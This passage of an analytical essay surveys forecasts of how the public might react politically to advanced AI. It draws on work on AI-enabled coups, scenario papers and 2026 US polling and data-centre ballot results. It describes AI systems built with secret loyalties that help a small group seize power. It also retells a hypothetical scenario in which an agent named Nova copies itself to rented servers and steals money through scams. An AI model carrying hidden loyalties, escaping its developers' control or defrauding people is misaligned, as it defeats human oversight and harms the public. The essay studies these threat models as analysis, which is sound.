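Neither case shows what would happen if almost nobody worked. India still needed its farmers and soldiers. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and among soldiers and police officers with elderly parents. Norway's oil reduced the government's need for taxes, but Norwegians still work in the country's businesses, civil service and army. No government has yet stopped needing people as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers all at once.

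The evidence suggests that economic usefulness helps people most when they can withhold their work and rulers cannot easily force them to continue. People also get bargaining power from votes and from the possibility that soldiers and officials will refuse orders. These might still protect them if AI took only their jobs, but the danger is much greater if AI also replaces the soldiers and officials who enforce the law.

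### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators have always needed other people. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has to win over soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse, stall or warn others. If AI systems can do these jobs and obey one person, that person no longer needs other people's cooperation.

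The authors describe three routes to this position. The leaders of a government or company could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to them. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into AI systems that other institutions later use. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and gain an overwhelming advantage in areas such as strategy and hacking.

In this account, protest matters largely because it affects the people who receive orders. In August 1991, opponents of reform tried to take over the Soviet government. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament building in Moscow, an elite security unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days. Two years earlier, a Chinese general had refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army killed many people. Human refusal is therefore an unreliable safeguard,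 but it sometimes works, whereas protesters could not persuade obedient machines to refuse orders.

On this argument, resistance stops working once the plotters control enough automated force to overcome everyone else. The public might see some of the preparations, since a large purchase of autonomous weapons would normally appear in a budget, but an AI system's secret loyalty would be hidden even from the government using it. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want safeguards in place beforehand: developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, independent experts should check the systems for secret loyalties, and no single office should have sole access to the strongest ones. Voters could demand these safeguards, but the account leaves most of the work to companies and governments. It includes little politics before a coup, and any protest afterwards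 would be a reaction that could not change the outcome.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, shares the worry about obedient AI. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), he imagines a government using AI tax officials to target its political opponents. These officials would not leak documents, blow the whistle or resign. Congress and the courts have also adopted AI much more slowly than the executive branch, so they may struggle to keep up.

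Barak disagrees that developers can rely on an AI system's character to prevent this. A human official can go home, talk to a neighbour and read the news, but an AI system on a classified network sees very little outside its task and may not realise that it is helping somebody seize power. Armed forces will also want systems that behave predictably in wartime, so they will press companies for models that refuse less. Barak would prefer to use AI as a monitor. The government could let it read secret files that no human auditor may see and then erase its memory, so that only its findings remain.

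This objection is strongest against AI systems that would leak secrets or act on their own judgement. It is weaker against systems that would only refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd, because that takes much less knowledge of the wider situation. Monitoring is also limited, because a report of wrongdoing helps only if the person who receives it is independent and has the power to act. An AI monitor could report wrongdoing in place of a whistleblower, but it would not take the place of soldiers who refuse orders, as soldiers did in Moscow.

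### The case against a smooth decline

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios underestimate how much people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* contains many feedback loops that make the problem worse and none that counteract it. People appear in it mostly as onlookers, although disruptive technological change has repeatedly produced organised resistance.

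The paper describes several ways this could happen again. People act on their interpretation of events, even if it is wrong. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause a run that makes it fail. Similarly, a layoff that the public blames on AI can feed a movement against AI even if bad management caused it. The people affected may also be better at organising than the textile workers of the past, since many are highly skilled professionals. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

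Jedlička also draws on reactance theory, the psychological finding that people who feel a freedom is threatened often become determined to restore it. An AI system that constantly guides and watches people could provoke this reaction in some and deep attachment in others, so society might split into one group that depends on AI and defends it, and another that defines itself by opposing both AI and its defenders. The split would also differ between countries. The European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions that Jedlička doubts they would all suffer the same "global and permanent" loss of control.

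Jedlička calls the most dramatic version of this response a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a threshold at which AI development itself changes radically. A social singularity happens when people's reaction to the approaching threshold becomes strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. It can happen before the technological singularity and might even prevent it.

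A social singularity is endogenous politics in its fullest form by definition, because protests that change nothing do not count as one. The concept is a useful reminder to consider such a turning point, but it cannot show that one is likely. Jedlička accepts that the timing of major upheavals is very hard to predict, and that society might undergo gradual disempowerment for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

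The historical examples show that people resist new technology, but the results of that resistance are less encouraging. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The protesters lost even though industry still needed workers and the state still needed human soldiers. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of these movements were often brief, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

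Kulveit and colleagues give strong reasons to expect weak resistance at a late stage, when the state can manage without workers or police. Those reasons are weaker for the years before that, when a worried public still has votes, jobs and relatives in the army. Their best argument about those early years is competition between countries, but it applies to some state functions more than others. A rival's autonomous weapons put much more pressure on a government to automate its armed forces than to automate its courts or local police.

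Much therefore depends on what the protesters ask for. Generous payments may end the protests but still leave people dependent on the state, whereas laws that keep people in charge of courts, police and weapons would preserve their ability to refuse orders later. Jedlička could be right about fierce conflict and the disempowerment paper right about how it ends, because a movement angry about lost income could accept the money without demanding that people keep control of weapons.

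### Barak's ways for the transition to go wrong

Barak's essay covers several possible disasters for the United States, and the public plays a different part in each:

| What goes wrong | What the public does | Type of politics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI for a catastrophic attack | It has little role beforehand | Absent |
| AI escapes human control | It has little role | Absent |
| AI creates a permanent underclass | Voters force the government to help, as long as democracy lasts | Endogenous |
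| Leaders use AI to end democracy | It has little role as the usual checks fail | Absent |
| Authoritarian countries overtake the United States | Fear of job losses turns people against AI, which may slow American progress | Endogenous |
| Many smaller problems combine in a "hot mess" | A backlash adds to the instability | Endogenous |

Barak thinks a permanent underclass is untenable in a democracy. Few politicians in either party strictly believe in free markets, and dislike of AI is one of the few things that unite both parties' voters. If AI caused widespread economic pain, the government would have to respond, though it would probably respond better if it had prepared.

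This is close to the opposite of the resource-curse argument, and the disagreement is about whether democracy would last. Windows on Theory treats mass poverty and authoritarian government as two separate dangers. Drago and Laine think mass poverty makes authoritarian government more likely, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' work loses less by ignoring their votes. If they are right, voters would have to use their power before unemployment had weakened it much.

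Barak considers the "hot mess" the most likely way for the transition to end badly, although he expects it to go well overall. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public hostility slows the construction of data centres. Compute becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and bars the public from all new models. The strongest AI remains available only for AI research and national security. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

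The public backlash matters much more in the first half of this story than in the second. Without the backlash, companies would have more compute and more people could afford to use it. But the terrorist attack could still happen, the government could still panic, and fear of China would still give it a reason to keep the strongest models for itself.

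## Scenarios in which society sets the pace

In most of the scenarios so far, laboratories set the pace and society tries to keep up. Other writers expect hospitals, courts, employers and regulators to determine how fast AI changes people's lives, however fast it improves in the laboratory. That would give the public years or decades to react. But a hospital can be slow to adopt AI for reasons that have nothing to do with voters, so slow change alone doesn't show that politics matters.

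### Invention, products and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages, which Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate with examples such as these:

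1. Invention: researchers develop a new capability, such as large language models.
2. Innovation: companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adoption: individuals learn to use the product, for instance to build simple apps.
4. Adaptation: organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of it.

Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up adaptation. Electricity is the standard example. Sarma and colleagues note that it produced no measurable productivity gains for decades. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout. The big gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

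Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety slows AI most where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they might be used. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of improvement had to be safe enough for real roads.

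Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access from use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. These figures are old by AI standards, but the distinction still matters because a company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, and most of them may go on working as before.

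### Friction from old rules and new anger

*AI as Normal Technology* counts regulation among the things that slow AI down. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and doctors face malpractice suits if they rely on bad advice. Most of these rules did not come from a public reaction to AI. A medical device would take just as long to get approval if AI caused half as many layoffs. As a forecast, the paper therefore treats politics mainly as exogenous, meaning that existing rules slow AI down but AI's effects do not lead voters to tighten them.

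Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", and politics has a larger role in the prescription. They don't think anyone can predict AI's social effects well, so they want governments to become good at responding to harm, which they call resilience. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives examples such as better cyber defences for schools and power grids, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer these measures to restrictions on which models companies may release.

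The 2026 essay also explains why governments might choose the restrictions anyway. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all three. A president acting alone can restrict AI companies, and doing so is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the firms that created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures. The essay thus outlines a form of endogenous politics, in which neglect leads to harm and harm leads to emergency powers. It leaves out voters, although public alarm is an obvious reason for a president to act.

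Slow institutions also delay the response to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, decisions will still depend on human brains and institutional schedules. An agency that takes years to approve an AI diagnostic tool may also take years to write a rule about a new danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on institutions being slow enough to hold back adoption but quick enough to deal with surprises, and their account of American government gives little reason to expect a quick response.

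Voters could slow adoption further without demanding drastic measures. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that the essay's argument against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws about present harms, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage. These are also the kinds of harm ordinary people complain about.

Public anger may be harder to overcome than the obstacles in the essay, most of which shrink as products improve and people learn to use them. The writer Jasmine Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, describes people who see AI as an elite project to resist. Proof that a chatbot is useful or a driverless car is safe would not change their minds, because they object to who is imposing the change. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* doubts that most people have formed a new worldview about AI. But if their anger is at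 elites, better products would not calm it either.

Some supporters of AI also see adoption as a political contest. In City Journal, advocates of faster deployment write that America's economic gains depend on AI spreading through the economy, and that public opinion will help decide whether it does. They want to build a pro-AI majority. On this view, adoption could speed up or slow down depending on which side organises better.

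### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's mid-2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most eager users set the speed of adoption, whatever the most cautious institutions do. Doctors can open a chatbot today even if their hospital spends years choosing a sepsis tool. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

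Narayanan and Kapoor think figures like this mislead. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Much of the other use was routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. The two sides are counting different things, and a doctor who checks a treatment plan against a chatbot has not handed over the decision. But the reply does show a weakness in using regulation to slow adoption, because a rule about what hospitals may buy does not cover the chatbots doctors use on their own phones.

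The AI Futures Project also thinks only three groups of adopters matter much for its scenario: the laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in July 2025, more than a year earlier than in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about whether competition will override caution.

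The AI Futures Project calls self-improvement "our key point of disagreement" with the essay. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that most predictions about its limits will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is close to this, but they say their argument would hold even if research sped up enormously, because the main limits lie outside the AI system. A better-designed model still can't skip a drug trial, change who is liable for a mistake or reorganise a company by itself.

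The two sides could both accept that research may advance quickly inside laboratories while adoption lags outside. Anthropic's figures on the rapid growth of automated research make the first part easier to believe than it was in 2025. The two sides still disagree about what a laboratory could do with vastly better AI before the rest of the world had adopted it. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to remove the obstacles in its way, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits outside the laboratory to hold, though they admit in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

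Kapoor and Narayanan's case that society sets the pace is stronger for AI's benefits than for its dangers. A cure for cancer has to go through trials, factories and clinics before it helps anyone, but they accept in their 2026 essay that a cyberattacker can do harm without waiting for slow organisations to adopt anything. The same would be true of an AI that escaped its developers' control, or of a government that used a new model to watch its opponents.

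Slow adoption could even weaken the public's influence on research. If companies take years to reorganise around AI, there will be fewer layoffs to protest, and voters may get little warning that research is accelerating.

### Leicht's political economy of takeoff

In the 2025 essay *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Anton Leicht treats public reaction as part of the takeoff. Leicht argues that building and spreading AI needs political support at every stage, from permits for data centres to public acceptance of new products, and describes several ways to lose that support.

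Leicht first warns that no majority is permanent. When the essay appeared, technology executives had openly allied themselves with the Republican Party, and AI companies were learning to make their case in Republican terms. Leicht thinks this also makes the companies sound Republican to Democrats. When Democrats return to power, they could cancel executive orders and regulate AI harshly, partly because Republicans had favoured it.

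A serious accident could turn the public against AI much faster than an election could. Workers whose jobs are at risk would defend them, and many would be lawyers, analysts and other professionals with money, influence and a public voice. Other people with no direct economic interest would be frightened by a future that looked alien to them. Trust in government and technology companies is so low that few people could credibly reassure them. A politician could direct this fear at a scapegoat, or use it to win support for a demand that had little to do with AI.

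Leicht does not think advocates of fast deployment can overcome these groups' opposition by citing benefits to the economy as a whole. The advocates would have to offer displaced workers something substantial and give them a say in how the change happens.

All of these political effects are endogenous. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports an early sign that investors take such opposition seriously: in a note, Morgan Stanley analysts called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint", particularly on data centres. But Leicht gives no dates or sizes for these effects, so the essay does not show that they would arrive before a takeoff ended. Leicht also allows an exception for extremely capable AI that could solve the political problems by itself. The AI Futures Project expects roughly that kind of AI, so the two accounts disagree less about politics than about what AI will be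 able to do.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Leicht's main example of an accident is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Leicht writes that the growth of American nuclear power stalled afterwards, and that the Soviet Union also became wary after the far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986.

American utilities stopped ordering new reactors in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, so the accident doesn't neatly explain why orders ended. The utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after that year's oil shock, and high interest rates made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for a decade.

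Construction costs were also rising, and politics explains only some of the increase. In 2020, Eash-Gates, Trancik and colleagues studied five decades of American reactor costs and attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Safety regulation accounted for only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings, the structures that keep radiation in. Politics and cost are still hard to separate fully, because a lawsuit or a new safety rule can delay a plant while its owner pays interest on the debt.

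The accident did give opponents new ways to stop plants. Federal regulators began to require plans for evacuating the area around each reactor. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no evacuation could work and refused to help plan one, and the state's governor supported the county. The local utility finished its Shoreham plant at a cost of about $6 billion, but the plant never operated commercially.

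France kept building reactors after the 1979 accident, so a halt was not inevitable. Its government had begun a large nuclear programme in 1974, and a single state-owned utility carried it out. A French county could not have blocked a reactor as Suffolk County did. Nuclear plants now supply about two-thirds of French electricity, compared with about a fifth in the United States.

Nuclear power therefore supports a weaker claim than Leicht's, that public alarm can end projects already in financial trouble, especially where local governments have a veto. An AI accident during an investment boom would probably do less damage to the industry than one during a slump. Opponents would also find AI harder to shut down than nuclear power, since companies can move a model to another data centre but cannot move a reactor.

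### Dockworkers, cranes and containers

Leicht's other, more recent precedent is a labor dispute at ports on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States. Dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024 and soon settled on wages, but a dispute over automation continued until January 2025. In December, Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union and said the savings from automation did not justify the harm to workers. The final contract bars fully automated equipment and ties some new machinery to guaranteed jobs.

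Leicht considers port automation almost obviously good policy and blames its defeat on a small lobby. The union did have great power, because it could close dozens of ports at once, but the economic case for automation was also weaker than Leicht suggests. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Automation reduces labour costs, but the equipment is expensive, so port operators had less reason to endure a long strike for it.

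An earlier conflict on the docks ended differently. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted new machinery in return for an employer-financed fund that paid for early retirement and protected wages. Employers could afford to pay for cooperation because containers saved so much money. According to *The Box*, Marc Levinson's history of the shipping container, loading loose cargo onto a ship cost nearly $6 a ton in 1956, while the first container voyage cut that to about 16 cents. After the agreement, containers eliminated most of the traditional work of loading ships.

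Dockworkers were well organised in both cases, so the size of the savings probably helps explain why they blocked one technology and accepted payment to allow the other. If AI saves as much as its developers expect, containers are the better comparison, and many professionals may accept compensation. They may get less than the dockworkers did, because few paralegals or software engineers can halt trade by stopping work for three days.

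### Five scenarios with ten endings

Leicht lists pressures without saying how they would combine. Özcan and colleagues do combine them, in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings, written to help policymakers test their plans. In several of them the public reacts strongly, with very different results:

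| Scenario | What the public does | What it changes | Type of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau ("Decentralised mayhem" ending) | Protests after hackers strip the safeguards from a downloadable AI | Too late to recall the model | Mostly one-way |
| Big AI ("Silicon blackmail" ending) | Protests over lost jobs and corporate power | Nothing in the story | One-way |
| Diplomacy | Demands stronger oversight after an AI escapes, and many people stop using AI | Governments pause releases and cooperate on safety | Endogenous |
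| Arms race | Protests against secret military projects | Very little | One-way |

In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and steals about $140,000, mostly through online scams. The damage is small, but the public now has a real example of an AI acting outside human control. The US president, "following his political instincts", asks companies to pause releases of new systems. Countries agree to jointly fund safety research, and the European Commission promises this research 35% of the computing capacity of the EU's new AI centres.

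Some people go further and refuse to use AI at all. They support businesses that guarantee human service, and their concerns begin to influence European policy. In 2029 a safety-minded company asks governments to halt development of its most dangerous kind of model, including work inside laboratories. The United States and China restrict only public releases. Research continues in private, partly because neither government trusts the other to stop.

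The backlash in Diplomacy therefore slows adoption without stopping research. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about this gap between research and adoption. In one ending, researchers solve the main safety problems and countries create a licensing system. In the other, the release ban keeps the newest models away from outside safety researchers, who have to test their ideas on older systems. Safety falls behind, and in 2031 the two governments start using advanced research agents in secure facilities. Both endings follow from the same public anger, so the anger can't explain why one turns out so much better.

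The second ending also does not fit the American electoral calendar. A "newly inaugurated" president makes this decision in July 2031, but regular inaugurations fall in January 2029 and January 2033. A president could take office in between after a death or resignation, but the story mentions neither. The scenario was apparently designed with less attention to elections than to AI capabilities.

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine core yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI automates research and whether countries sign a safety agreement. These give 512 combinations. The team discarded the ones it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest into about ten types of scenario.

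Public backlash was on the initial list but not among the nine factors. The team defined it as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, which is an extremely high bar and measures opinion rather than organised opposition. The team left out backlash because they saw it as an earlier cause of other factors, such as a safety agreement, and left out job losses because they saw them as a result of what AI can do. Leaving out both makes sense for a method that needs its factors to be as independent as possible, but it separates job losses from the backlash they can cause.

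The writers then reintroduce the public scenario by scenario. Diplomacy lists "Public concern drives government action" among its starting assumptions, but Arms race doesn't. The incident with Nova explains why people are angry, but governments listen largely because Diplomacy assumes they will.

The range is still much wider than in *AI 2027*, because the Centre for Future Generations did not have to follow the most likely path and could include a successful backlash without claiming that one was likely. It assigns no probabilities, so although the public clearly changes government policy in one of the five scenarios, that doesn't imply a one-in-five chance. The selection also leans towards trouble, since the team left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse as less useful for planning.

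The case for branching is stronger for politics than for technology. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which follows a single storyline, was remarkably accurate about AI. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded this. Branching scenarios can also get the technology wrong. The Plateau scenario has AI progress levelling off by late 2026, which has not happened.

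## From discontent to votes: the American record of 2025 and 2026

All the main scenarios predate the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which tested how far unease about AI would affect how people voted. By then, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Only about 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, yet the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local contests. Opinion, salience, organisation and votes therefore need to be examined separately.

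### What Americans think of AI

In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% said it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was too slow. The margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample but would be about 5 points for a group a third that size, so the Republican majority is less certain than the Democratic one.

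*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many think so about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half give competing with China the same importance. President Trump, by contrast, has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, and 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles AI.

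In a poll released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. But people can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen without expecting it. When the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 27% said yes (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

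Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. The major backlash in *AI 2027* starts with leaked evidence of a misaligned AI, so it depends on the less common fear.

Because wording matters this much, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys of adults that asked different questions. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, after one such poll found that 20% of young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample. Four of the five surveys are below. Gallup's negative figure comes from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

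| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Nearly 40% see more harm than good | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% are more concerned than excited | 9% are more excited |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society | 2% call it "extremely good" |

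The fifth survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (1,320 adults), also found more negative than positive views. The positive share is much higher in Quinnipiac's poll largely because Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, which 37% of Pew's respondents chose.

Most people who want change want AI development to slow down rather than stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar preference for slowing over stopping. Support for rules is broader, with 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents saying they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

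### Opinion has moved less than AI has

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked its question every year since 2021. The share of adults who are more concerned than excited was 37% that year and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to the public, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, even though AI systems improved enormously over those three years. More than a third of adults still choose the middle answer, so this stability can't be explained by everyone having already made up their minds.

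Other general measures also show little sign of a steady rise. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good went from 55% in March 2026 to 53% in September, even though the second poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. Gallup's equivalent figure rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, but only after two years of improving attitudes.

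Some specific fears have grown faster. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

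Alarming events alone are unlikely to explain that worry, since they should have made both groups more worried. Part of the explanation is probably that people take cues from politicians they trust, and a Republican president has been arguing against a slowdown. YouGov recruits volunteers online, so its exact numbers warrant some caution. Pew's random sample shows a smaller gap on a different question, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. The two groups differ more in how strongly they worry. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

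This complicates the political brake described earlier, in which visible disruption steadily adds to opposition. Hostility to AI in general jumped once and then levelled off. These figures give little support to scenarios in which each new model makes the public angrier. Such scenarios also tend to leave out the fact that an event can sway only one party's voters.

### Why so few people voted on AI

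The most direct evidence of how much AI mattered to voters comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said at a Newsweek event that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

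Earlier polls also found AI low among voters' priorities. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's survey listed AI among their top two issues. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in the spring, 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), Saad found that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities just before the election. These pollsters asked different questions, so the figures do not show that salience fell from 6% to 1%.

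Even voters who expect AI to cause human extinction seem to give it little weight as a political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, and 25% thought so without ranking AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen ranked AI as a top issue, which is almost the same after allowing for rounding. Expecting extinction therefore appears to make very little difference to whether people treat AI as a political priority.

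There is a similar gap between general and personal beliefs about jobs. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but Gallup's 27% suggests that far fewer workers fear for their own. Voters care about how people like them are doing, so this could change quickly once layoffs reach their friends and colleagues.

The 1% figure probably understates AI's influence, because voters may have counted some of its effects under other issues. Someone angry that a data centre had raised their electricity bill would most likely name the cost of living. But AI also had little effect on how people chose between candidates, because the parties didn't offer them a clear choice on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

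Wlezien's formula for dissatisfaction shows why this matters. Suppose a voter who wants strict AI regulation puts herself at 9 on a ten-point scale, the Democratic candidate at 5 and the Republican at 4. She is then 4 points from the Democrat and 5 from the Republican. If AI has a weight of 0.10, it adds 0.40 to her dissatisfaction with the Democrat and 0.50 to her dissatisfaction with the Republican, a difference of only 0.10. If health care has a weight of 0.30, and she is 1 point from the Democrat and 6 from the Republican on it, that issue makes a difference of 1.50. Doubling the weight on AI would hardly affect her choice, and if both candidates were equally far from her on AI, no weight would affect it.

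More salience alone would therefore not turn discontent into votes for one side. At least one candidate also has to take a visibly different position.

### Data centres on the ballot

Local ballot measures avoid both problems. Each covers one subject, so voters don't have to weigh it against health care or the president, and approving a measure leads to a different result than rejecting it.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They approved 27 that restricted development or expressed opposition to it, and rejected 13 that would have supported or helped construction, according to Mills. In the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for data centres, but this is weak evidence of enthusiasm for them because the requirement would also have covered other developments. A CNBC story quoted in Political Wire's *Voters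 Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) describes all 41 measures as restrictions, overlooking the 13 that favoured construction.

Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, about the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Five others, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans. Some of the Illinois measures were advisory and had no legal force.

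These towns are not a random sample of the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where a developer has proposed something or opponents are already organised. But national polls suggest that many other places would vote the same way. Seven in ten American adults oppose an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all adults strongly oppose one (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). Opposition also crosses party lines. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at the Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas did not differ much in how they voted on data centres.

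People opposed data centres for practical reasons. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Residents also complained about noise from cooling systems and the amount of land the buildings take up.

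It is unclear how much of this resistance is about AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* put much of it down to ordinary objections to building nearby, and people could make nearly the same complaints about a large warehouse or a power station. Two pieces of evidence suggest that by the autumn people were objecting to more than construction near their homes. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, which goes well beyond keeping one out of their own town. And in Buchanan's focus groups, people called the buildings "soulless", noted that hardly anyone works in them, and wondered whether technology companies would use them for surveillance. When he explained that data centres run services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine.

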